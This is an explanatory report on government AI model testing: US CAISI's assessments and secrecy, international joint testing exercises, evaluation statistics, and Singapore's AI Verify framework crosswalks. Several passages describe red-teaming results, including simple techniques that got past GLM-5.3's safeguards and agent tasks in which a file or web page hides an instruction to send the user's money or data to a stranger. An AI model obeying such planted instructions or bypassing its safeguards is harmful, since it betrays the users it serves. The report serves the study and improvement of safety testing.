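On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies a larger role in assessing AI models. According to a letter from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, the order requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The director of the NSA decides when the government may share its assessments with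 developers and researchers.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on that story, said the centre was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre the week before.

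Fall resigned in July after about three months. Khanna's letter mentions the resignation but also cites reports that the White House had forced Fall out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the centre's acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in early November.

In August the administration finalised the voluntary framework but did not disclose it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

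### What the centre has published since

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's website shows that this is too strong:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability |
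| Autumn | Practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on uplift studies |

An *uplift study* measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it, as AISI's biology study did. The centre is taking comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) until 22 February 2027. Agreed methods would be valuable because a study's result depends heavily on who takes part and what help the comparison group gets.

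The centre's September assessment found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable at hacking among models with downloadable weights. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so readers have reason to want a second opinion. The centre's report provided one on the model's hacking ability, though an assessment by a laboratory outside the United States would have been a stronger check.

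If there was an instruction to stop publishing, either it was narrower than reported or the White House later relaxed it. The public record is consistent with a limit on certain subjects. Since the centre became CAISI, every assessment of a particular model that NIST lists has been of a Chinese model. The public learns about American models mostly when the centre uses them for comparison, as in the GLM-5.2 report.

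The centre's reports on Chinese models have also stopped covering censorship. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study whether those models repeat Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. The DeepSeek report that September covered censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report has sections on general ability, hacking, hijacking and safeguards, and none on censorship. Khanna asked the Commerce Department whether the centre would test for censorship in future.

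### The argument over secrecy

Supporters of the new arrangement reasonably argue that the NSA knows more about hacking than NIST does, and that some of what it knows would be dangerous to reveal in a test. A classified process can also use real military targets and undisclosed flaws, which a public benchmark could not include. Budd accepts this part of the argument and praises the NSA's expertise.

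In the letter, Budd objects to losing the centre's publications, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that its reports on DeepSeek let American businesses avoid insecure Chinese products. Budd asks the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and to publish "to the extent possible". Khanna is more concerned about the lack of a permanent head and what the government may be failing to learn about Chinese propaganda. Both want the centre to do more work on China, so their agreement does not show that Congress wants the centre to publish results on American models.

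Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political staff could alter or tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

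The centre would find it hard to resist such pressure. Its responsibilities are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so an administration could change them without asking Congress, even if the centre had more money.

### Is the testing still voluntary?

The June order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and a developer that has signed no agreement has no known legal duty to submit a model. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

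That seems right as a description of the pressure on companies. A developer that has watched the government pull a competitor's product is unlikely to treat an invitation to submit its next model as optional. But it is less clear that the government bases its decisions on the tests. It has intervened only twice, both times in one summer, and might have acted on intelligence or for political reasons, without using any test score. Outsiders cannot know what it relied on until it publishes the framework.

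An open licensing system would have some advantages over this one. When American regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, the emissions limit was public and the company knew what it had to explain. An AI developer would likewise want to know what level of hacking ability triggers a delay, how the government measures that ability, how much uncertainty it allows, and where to appeal. Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to rule out, which is a particular problem when officials have quarrelled publicly with one of the companies they test.

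The centre's work also suffers if companies believe that a high score can stop a sale, because they then have more reason to dispute its methods and less reason to help its staff bring out a model's full capabilities. The centre has so far depended on that help.

### Which results should stay secret

The centre has good reasons to keep some things secret. Like AISI, it has to protect its test questions and any details that would help someone carry out an attack or build a weapon. An unreleased model is also a trade secret, and a company might stop cooperating if it expected the press to report the model's faults before launch. This is the strongest reason for withholding results on American models, but it no longer applies once the model is on sale.

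National security is a weaker reason for withholding an overall score. The centre has said publicly that, of the models anyone can download, GLM-5.3 is the best at hacking, which is useful to a criminal choosing a model. It is hard to see why a similar score for an American model, which runs on its developer's servers behind safeguards, would be more dangerous. The reports on Chinese models also already reveal much about the size of the American lead, including Mythos Preview's 57.2% on ExploitBench. This weakens the possible argument that overall scores would show rivals exactly how large that lead is.

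When a measurement body keeps its results secret, other laboratories cannot repeat its tests or find mistakes in them. The difference between 21.4% and 24% for GLM-5.2 became known only because both figures were public. Secrecy also removes a defence against political interference. In the AD-X2 affair, the Commerce Department silenced the bureau, but it also asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the bureau's work, and the Academy found the data sound. Outside reviewers with security clearance could review classified AI tests in a similar way if the government let them report their conclusions.

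Selective publication can also mislead readers, even if every published number is correct. Suppose the centre tests ten Chinese and ten American models and finds serious weaknesses in five of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will see five weak Chinese models and no weak American ones. They might reasonably choose an American product because they think American models are less likely to have serious weaknesses, although the centre found them equally often in both groups.

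The government could reduce these drawbacks without revealing much. It could list the models it has tested and the test dates, and add the method and a broad result for each model once it is on sale, while keeping the questions and the dangerous details classified. It could also publish the framework's criteria, since companies need to see the standard in order to meet it. Publishing the figure of more than 40 evaluations was a small step in this direction, but the announcement that contained it is now missing from the centre's news list.

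## Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes

AISI and the American centre, which assessed Kimi K3 together, both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members have published three joint testing exercises. The exercises have uncovered many practical problems with AI tests, but they provide much less evidence on whether two institutes that test the same model separately will get the same result.

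### Ten members

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its members changed the name in December 2025 after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year.

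Members have different reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American centre wants technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for American interests in the Network. China is not a member, although Chinese companies make several of the models members test.

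### The first two exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, testing one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three sets of questions. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, calls the pilot a proof of concept. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of the institutes' roles, reports that the American institute ran one of the sets in 14 languages and that the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

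The second exercise, in February 2025, focused more closely on language. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran them on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts were designed to get the models to help with crimes, reveal private information, violate copyright or ignore their instructions. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

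Another AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and staff who knew the language checked its verdicts. Adan and colleagues report that the judge and the staff disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, with the highest rate in Japanese, at 18.9%. Mixed responses were hard to judge. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

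Britain led a smaller part of the joint testing, on hacking. Members agreed on their prompts in advance and used AISI's Inspect evaluation framework. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that these steps saved time members would otherwise have spent reconciling their interpretations and logs.

Australia and Japan also repeated Singapore's tests in Mandarin and Japanese, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These repeats are the closest the exercises have come to a comparison between laboratories.

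### The third exercise: fraud and leaks

The third exercise tested *agents*, which are AI models that plan, use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The Network published the results in July 2025 to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Every member except the United States took part. Adan and colleagues looked for later exercises up to October 2026 and found none.

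Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Each agent received 156 tasks in English and the same tasks in Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks openly asked for help with wrongdoing, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In the rest, the agent had to notice a risk for itself, such as a password in one of the tweets a user asked it to post. The tools only simulated these actions.

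The testers used two agents, which the report does not name. Model A was large and closed, meaning its developer had not released the weights, and Model B was smaller and had downloadable weights. An agent passed a criminal task only if it refused outright. When a task contained a hidden instruction, the agent failed if it either carried out that instruction or refused the user's innocent request. Averaged across the languages, Model A passed about 46% of the tasks and Model B about 23%.

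These rates reflect both safety and competence. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. The Canadian team found that Model B did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information, but suspected that this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, not because its safeguards were stronger. When agents complied with a harmful request, they often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi. The team therefore expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

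### When an AI judge marks the work

Two other AI models judged the agents. Each received the complete record of an attempt, including the task, the agent's reasoning, its tool use and its final answer. Human annotators judged the same records, and the organisers kept the AI verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the annotators.

The first judge, Model C, disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language. Model D, a smaller model whose developer says it supports only English, disagreed on 23 to 41%. Averaged across languages, the rates were about 23% for Model C and 28% for Model D, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

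The judges were too lenient in most languages. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another case, a judge recognised that the agent had started a forbidden task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

Errors of this size could change the conclusion of a test. The humans passed Model B on about 23% of its tasks. If a judge wrongly passed another 23%, Model B would appear as safe as Model A. In practice a judge also wrongly fails some tasks, which partly cancels out the wrong passes, but nobody can tell how many without having people check a sample.

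The human verdicts were also an imperfect reference. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. In the report, the Canadian team's analysis gives Model A a pass rate of 57% in English, while the French team's gives 60%. The two teams may have treated the unjudgeable cases differently.

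### The third exercise: which settings changed the hacking scores

AISI led the cybersecurity part, which it ran with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They tested two models with downloadable weights, Model E and Model F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in Intercode. Cybench and Intercode are public collections of hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden flag.

The three bodies began with the same baseline: ten attempts at each task, a command line, a tool for running Python programs, and a limit of 2.5 million *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. They set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.7. They then changed one setting at a time.

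| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task collection | Cybench or Intercode | The largest effect. In one set of runs Model E solved 10.5% of Cybench and 67.5% of Intercode |
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F hardly changed |
| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
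| Tools | Removal of the command line or the Python tool | No significant effect overall, though the models used far more tokens |
| Attempts | Up to ten per task | The uncertainty stopped falling after about five |

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. This doesn't show that it needed a larger budget, because it was mostly repeating itself. In 55% of its attempts, it restated nearly the same plan from one step to the next. More capable models may make better use of a larger budget, so Seah and colleagues advise testers to first find the point of diminishing returns for each set of tasks.

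When the testers removed the Python tool, the models ran Python from the command line instead. Removing the tool had little effect because the two tools overlapped, so the result doesn't show that a model can do without tools.

Faults in the test were a more serious problem. A search for error messages found signs of a technical fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one Intercode task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten times, apparently because their isolated computer could not reach a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser. A better model might have worked around some of these faults, but a tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed the model for all the resulting failures.

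The report also contradicts itself about temperature. Its detailed analysis finds that Model E's scores fell, by about 39% on Intercode between the lowest and highest temperatures. Its list of key findings says that Model F's accuracy declined and Model E was "largely unaffected", and AISI's summary repeats this. The detailed figures support the analysis. However, the testers had limited Model F's randomness in other ways, which may be why temperature affected it less.

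### When do two institutes disagree?

A small gap between two institutes' scores may be due to chance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the guidance known as NIST AI 800-3, provides the statistics needed to check. It defines *benchmark accuracy* as a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* as its performance on all similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, warns that evaluators often publish one score without making clear which kind of accuracy it measures.

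Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Institute A reports 200 successes in 400 attempts (50%), and Institute B reports 224 (56%). Some tasks are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible, so its success rates across tasks have a standard deviation of 0.35.

On these 40 tasks, the only source of chance variation is that the model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The average variance of an attempt is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.35², or 0.1275. The standard error of A's score is therefore

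√(0.1275 ÷ 400) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

B's is practically the same.

To estimate how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind, an institute must also allow for the choice of tasks, because another 40 might have been easier or harder. This adds a second term:

√(0.1275 ÷ 400 + 0.35² ÷ 40) = 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points.

The comparison between the institutes should use a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points for each score. Both institutes used the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would have raised both scores and left the gap between them unchanged. The standard uncertainty of the gap is 1.8 × √2, or about 2.5 points. Doubling it, as metrologists do, gives an expanded uncertainty of 5.05 points before rounding. The 6-point gap is 1.19 times the expanded uncertainty, so the institutes' results disagree.

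If they had used 5.8 by mistake, the expanded uncertainty would have been about 16 points, and the two scores would have seemed to agree. The mistake is easy to make because a common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. NIST points out that this gives too wide a range for benchmark accuracy.

The calculation cannot tell the institutes which of them is wrong, or whether either is. For that they would have to compare their logs.

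A government that wants to know how good the model is at hacking needs the larger standard error, 5.8 points, which makes A's score of 50% compatible with a true rate of about 38% to 62% on similar tasks. Extra attempts at each task would hardly narrow this range. If A made 100 attempts per task instead of ten, the standard error for these tasks would fall from 1.8 to 0.6 points, but the standard error for new tasks would fall only from 5.8 to 5.6. A would need 160 tasks to halve it.

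Writing that many good tasks is expensive, so NIST suggests getting more information from each one by using *generalized linear mixed models*, which work much like the item response theory in the American centre's reports on Chinese models. When NIST tried the method on results from 22 AI models, it usually gave narrower ranges than simple averaging, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

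The method can also reveal differences that average scores don't show. A set of models scored about 83% both on questions about a table of penguins and on questions about logical fallacies. The models tended to get each penguin question consistently right or consistently wrong. Their answers to each fallacy question varied more between attempts, which a user who can ask only once would want to know.

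### What a key comparison would add

In some ways, AI institutes could compare their work more easily than national laboratories can. In a key comparison, laboratories may have to pass a physical weight from one to the next for years. All ten members of the AI network can receive copies of a model on the same day, and the copies don't wear out. A comparison with fixed tasks could be finished in weeks.

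The published exercises lack several features that make a key comparison useful, including a reference value for the institutes' scores. The true success rate of a model on Cybench is unknown, but members could use a weighted mean of their own results as the reference value, as laboratories do when they compare measurements of a mass standard.

The published results of the exercises also do not let readers compare institutes. Singapore ran the main fraud tests for every language. The report on the hacking tests gives scores by model and setting, so readers cannot tell whether Australia and Britain got the same baseline score. They cannot repeat the work either, since the report does not name any of the models.

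Finally, an institute with an outlying result faces no consequences. The Network has no equivalent of the metrologists' public database of capability claims, so an institute that did poorly would have no published claim to withdraw or correct.

AISI's summary says that the organisers were mainly interested in methods rather than results, which is reasonable in such a young field. They did not intend to grade one another. Metrology institutes took years to accept review by foreign colleagues, and AI institutes may likewise want to run a few rounds of tests in private before they publish their scores side by side.

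The AI institutes would also need to treat outliers differently from measurement laboratories in some tests. When ten laboratories weigh the same object and one result is far too high, the most likely explanation is a mistake. But suppose nine AI institutes find that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the tenth gets 60% with a better prompt. Unless the model cheated, the tenth institute has come closest to measuring what the model can do, and the average would understate its ability.

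A comparison could therefore have two rounds. In the first, every institute would use identical settings, and the scores should agree within their uncertainties. In the second, each would try to get the best performance it could, and the spread of scores would show how much the result depends on the tester's skill.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

The Network has put more of its recent effort into written advice. In February 2026 members published a list of agreed principles, such as stating a test's purpose in advance and reporting uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members had not settled, including how much to publish about dangerous abilities and how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

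In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer or an AI judge can mark. It covers how to choose a test, set it up, run it and look for faults.

Much of the advice deals with problems the exercises exposed. Evaluators should check an AI judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. They should start with small trial runs, keep complete logs, and read the records of failed attempts. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, because its performance can differ between them.

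The document allows evaluators comparing models to give each one a different prompt if they want to find out the most it can do, but they should always mark the answers in the same way. If they vary the prompts, they should develop each prompt on one group of tasks and calculate the final score on another. Otherwise the prompt may be tailored to the questions used for scoring and exaggerate the model's ability.

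When a test is small, this precaution can leave too few tasks for a precise result. As a starting point, the document suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score. For a collection of 40, that leaves about ten to score. In the example of institutes A and B, the standard error for new tasks would then double from 5.8 to 11.6 points. The document calls the percentages only a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in each group matters more.

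Its scope is narrow. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results, and it also leaves out:

- agents, although many of its practices apply to them
- attempts to get round a model's safeguards
- a model's tendencies, as opposed to its abilities
- studies of how much AI helps people do a task
- expert assessment of specialised work
- tests in open-ended, real-world settings.

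Most of the tests that governments care about are on that list. The Kimi K3 assessment tested an agent, AISI's biology study measured how much AI helped people, and its anthrax exercise involved attacking a model's safeguards. The document refers readers to other guidance on several of these subjects. Automated question sets are a sensible starting point for new evaluators, but many older ones no longer distinguish the best models from one another, as the American centre's mathematics results showed.

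The Network has also not followed the order Kaneko sets out for quantum technology, in which consistent results come before the written document. No published exercise has yet checked whether two institutes that follow the document get the same score. The AI Security Institute says members will next work on common practices for problems at the forefront of the field, especially testing agents.

### Who runs the models

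Members have had very different roles in the joint exercises. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did in each exercise. The resulting 29 records cover ten members in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third. The researchers recorded the power to design a test separately from control over the computers and models needed to run it.

| Institute | Exercises it led, in whole or part | Exercises in which it ran models |
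|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | None recorded |
| Kenya | 0 | None recorded |

The lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise, its staff checked and analysed the Kiswahili responses. For the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking records. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Four institutes helped design the third exercise without leading it, and Kenya's is the only one not recorded as running a model.

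This affects the quality of the results as well as fairness. The AI judges did especially badly in Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice had little control over how the judges worked. In a key comparison, by contrast, even a small institute makes its own measurement. An institute that only checks another's output can find mistakes in the marking, but it has no independent score to compare with the original.

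Money alone does not explain how the members divided the work. Canada is rich, but its role was close to Kenya's. It translated prompts, checked responses and wrote analyses. Its institute may have preferred this work, or the members may have split the tasks this way to save time.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that public documents cannot settle which explanation is right for either Canada or Kenya. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so "none recorded" does not mean that an institute never ran a model. Seven of the 29 records are essentially blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. Three researchers coded the African projects and exercises separately and resolved their differences by discussion, but did not publish a statistic on how often they initially disagreed. They plan to interview participants about how the institutes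 agreed on their roles.

The study recommends that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work, including its scoring. It also recommends that organisers check AI judges separately in each language. Free testing software makes this easier, but a small institute still needs computing power and staff.

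## Singapore's AI Verify and the tables that map one AI framework to another

Singapore helped lead all three of the Network's joint exercises, and it has also worked on a problem that joint tests do not address. A company selling AI products in two countries may have to show that it follows two different frameworks. Since 2022 Singapore's government has offered companies AI Verify, a free checklist with testing software. With NIST, it has also published *crosswalks*, tables that match items in AI Verify to items in American guidance. A crosswalk can save a company a lot of reading, but it does not show that a product passing one country's test would pass the other's.

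### The checklist and the tests

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Singapore's data protection commission launched AI Verify in May 2022 and made it open source in June 2023. The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now looks after it. Google, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and other companies advised on the design, so some likely users of the checklist helped shape it.

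The *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and human oversight. Each principle has desired outcomes, processes for achieving them, and evidence that the company should keep. For example, one outcome under transparency is that the company tells users when an incident has occurred. The process is to have a way of telling them, and the evidence is a communication plan. The company marks each check "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation.

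The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page lists 106 checks for generative AI. Most require documents. For example, a company with a communication plan can truthfully answer "yes" even if nobody has used the plan in an emergency.

A few checks require technical tests. The original software, which the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) describes, was built for conventional models, such as one that sorts loan applicants into safe and risky. It has three tests:

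- Fairness: how much the model's error rates differ between groups of people.
- Explainability: how much each piece of information, such as income, contributed to the result.
- Robustness: how far accuracy falls when testers add noise to the data.

Chatbots need different tests because their answers are open-ended. The foundation released a second toolkit, Moonshot, for products built on language models. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2024), Moonshot runs standard sets of questions, automates *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and produces a report for customers and other interested parties. It is open source, like Britain's Inspect.

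Under the framework, which sets no pass mark for these tests, the company should ask suitable people, such as its product manager or risk team, whether the scores are acceptable for the intended use. If a company completes the checklist without an outside auditor, the result is a supplier's declaration.

### AI Verify in 2026

IMDA updated the framework for generative AI in May 2025. That spring it ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms. More than 100 people from over 30 organisations took part, according to the AI Verify Foundation, and a permanent scheme for such pairings followed. This is evidence of interest in testing, but it does not show how many companies complete the checklist or whether their products become safer.

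Companies that want outside testers also need to know which ones are competent. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms. The foundation, which also supplies the checklist and the software, has since accredited the first firms. It checks their technical skill, finances and good standing, and accredits each one for a defined scope of work.

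IMDA presented the scheme on 14 October alongside a guide to testing AI agents and a taskforce on AI-enabled cyber threats, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The guide has four steps, beginning with identifying risks and designing tests. It covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). A tester who read only an agent's final answer could miss that the agent had opened a confidential file while producing it.

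### What a crosswalk row contains

Published crosswalks map AI Verify to several other frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. NIST's framework is voluntary American guidance from 2023 that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and companies can be certified under it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compared both with AI Verify and found that they overlap a lot but differ in their level of detail.

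The most detailed table is from NIST (2025). It matches more than 200 suggested actions for generative AI to AI Verify's checks, but gives only item numbers, so readers have to look up both texts. The table below paraphrases three matches, using the wording of the broader NIST items that the actions fall under. The last column is an interpretation, because the published table does not describe how the items relate.

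| Subject | NIST's framework | AI Verify | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound testing (Map 2.3, Safety 4.10) | Document how tests are designed, how data are chosen and whether tests measure the intended concept | The same, in almost the same words | Nearly equal |
| Risks that are hard to measure (Measure 3.2, Safety 4.7.1) | Consider ways to track risks that have no good metric yet | The same, and also record the remaining risk and why the company accepts it | AI Verify asks for more |
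| Suppliers' failures (Govern 6.2, Safety 4.5.2) | Have a contingency plan for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from other companies | A contingency plan, continuous monitoring of suppliers' systems, and contracts that assign liability | AI Verify asks for more |

Suppose a Singaporean company has a plan in case its AI supplier's service fails, and an American customer asks how the company meets Govern 6.2 in NIST's framework. Its staff can use the crosswalk to find check 4.5.2 in AI Verify, where they have already filed the plan. The crosswalk saves less work for a company that starts with NIST's framework. That company can reuse its plan for AI Verify, but it may still have to monitor the supplier and rewrite the contract.

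The foundation has said the first crosswalk would help reduce the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* goes further, describing it as a guide to how adopting one framework can meet the other's criteria. This overstates the overlap, since meeting NIST's item in the suppliers row would leave part of AI Verify's item unmet.

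The 2025 table also gives every NIST action at least one match, and readers cannot tell close matches from loose ones. INCITS's *ISO IEC 23894 Crosswalk to the NIST AI RMF*, which covers an international standard on AI risk, is more informative about gaps. It identifies the standard's clause on communication and consultation as having no match in NIST's framework.

### Five ways for two requirements to relate

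NIST has a more precise method, though it was developed for cybersecurity and privacy. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) explain that a plain crosswalk records only that two items are related. It saves readers "a little time", but they still have to study both documents to find out how the items are related. One alternative uses five relationships from set theory.

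| Relationship | Requirement A | Requirement B |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Report serious failures within three days | Report serious failures within 72 hours |
| A is a subset of B | Test in English | Test in English and Malay |
| A is a superset of B | Test accuracy and speed | Test accuracy |
| A intersects with B | Test in English and Malay | Test in English and Tamil |
| No relationship | Keep a backup of the model | Publish a privacy policy |

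In the NIST matches above, Measure 3.2 is a subset of AI Verify's check 4.7.1.

The person making the table must also state whether the comparison is based on the wording, the meaning, or the results of carrying out the requirements. This choice can change the answer. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST requirements on managing identities and passwords that are nearly identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The requirements only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

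Comparing the results of two requirements comes closest to what a regulator wants to know. But even for this comparison, an expert predicts the results, and the method does not require anyone to carry out the requirements and check.

In March 2026 the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applied the five types to an AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It marked the clause on the standard's scope as having no relationship to any of the framework's controls.

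### Overlap does not carry along a chain

With many national frameworks, it is tempting to link two of them through a third. Suppose frameworks A, B and C each require two tests of a chatbot:

| Framework | Required tests |
|---|---|
| A | Spelling mistakes; reworded questions |
| B | Reworded questions; hidden instructions |
| C | Hidden instructions; loss of internet connection |

Frameworks A and B both include tests with reworded questions, and B and C both include tests for hidden instructions, but A and C have nothing in common. A company that had met A's requirements and followed the mappings from A to B and from B to C might wrongly believe it had done part of the work for C.

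If B includes everything in A, and C includes everything in B, then C includes everything in A. To draw that conclusion, the user has to know which relationship each link represents, and a plain crosswalk doesn't include that information.

One chain of links in the published tables seems to break in this way. In the first crosswalk, NIST (2023) matched its item on workforce diversity and inclusion, Govern 3, to several parts of AI Verify, including Robustness 6.1. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) then matched Robustness 6.1 to the controls on data in ISO/IEC 42001. A reader who followed both links would expect Govern 3 to correspond to those data controls. But the NIST table that maps directly to a final draft of the ISO standard matches Govern 3 to items such as human resources, staff competence and impact assessment, and to none of the data controls.

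Both older tables also cite a twelfth AI Verify heading, "Organisational Considerations", which the 2025 edition does not have. A company that looked up the tables' item numbers in the current edition could therefore find the wrong requirement.

### Two meanings of "robustness testing"

A crosswalk relates the requirements of one AI framework to those of another in words, so it cannot turn a score on one test into a score on another. It has no conversion factor like the one between pounds and kilograms. A pound is exactly 0.45359237 kilograms, and anyone can convert a weight without weighing the object again because both units measure the same quantity.

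AI frameworks can use the same term, such as "robustness", to mean different things. For language models, AI Verify suggests adding typos, synonyms or hostile changes to a set of questions, then comparing the scores. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, count only changes without hostile intent as robustness and put attacks under safety. Both definitions are reasonable, but a table that matched them by name would hide the difference.

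Two hypothetical frameworks both require "robustness testing". Under Framework X, testers add typing errors to 1,000 questions, and accuracy may fall by up to 5 percentage points. Under Framework Y, testers make 500 attempts to trick the system into breaking its rules, and up to 2% may succeed.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with typing errors | 87% | 82% |
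| Result under X | Pass | Fail |
| Successful attacks | 60 of 500 (12%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |
| Result under Y | Fail | Pass |

Both requirements are for robustness testing, so a crosswalk would probably match them. A government that accepted a pass under X in place of a pass under Y would approve System 1, which failed against 12% of the attacks, and reject System 2, which resisted nearly all of them.

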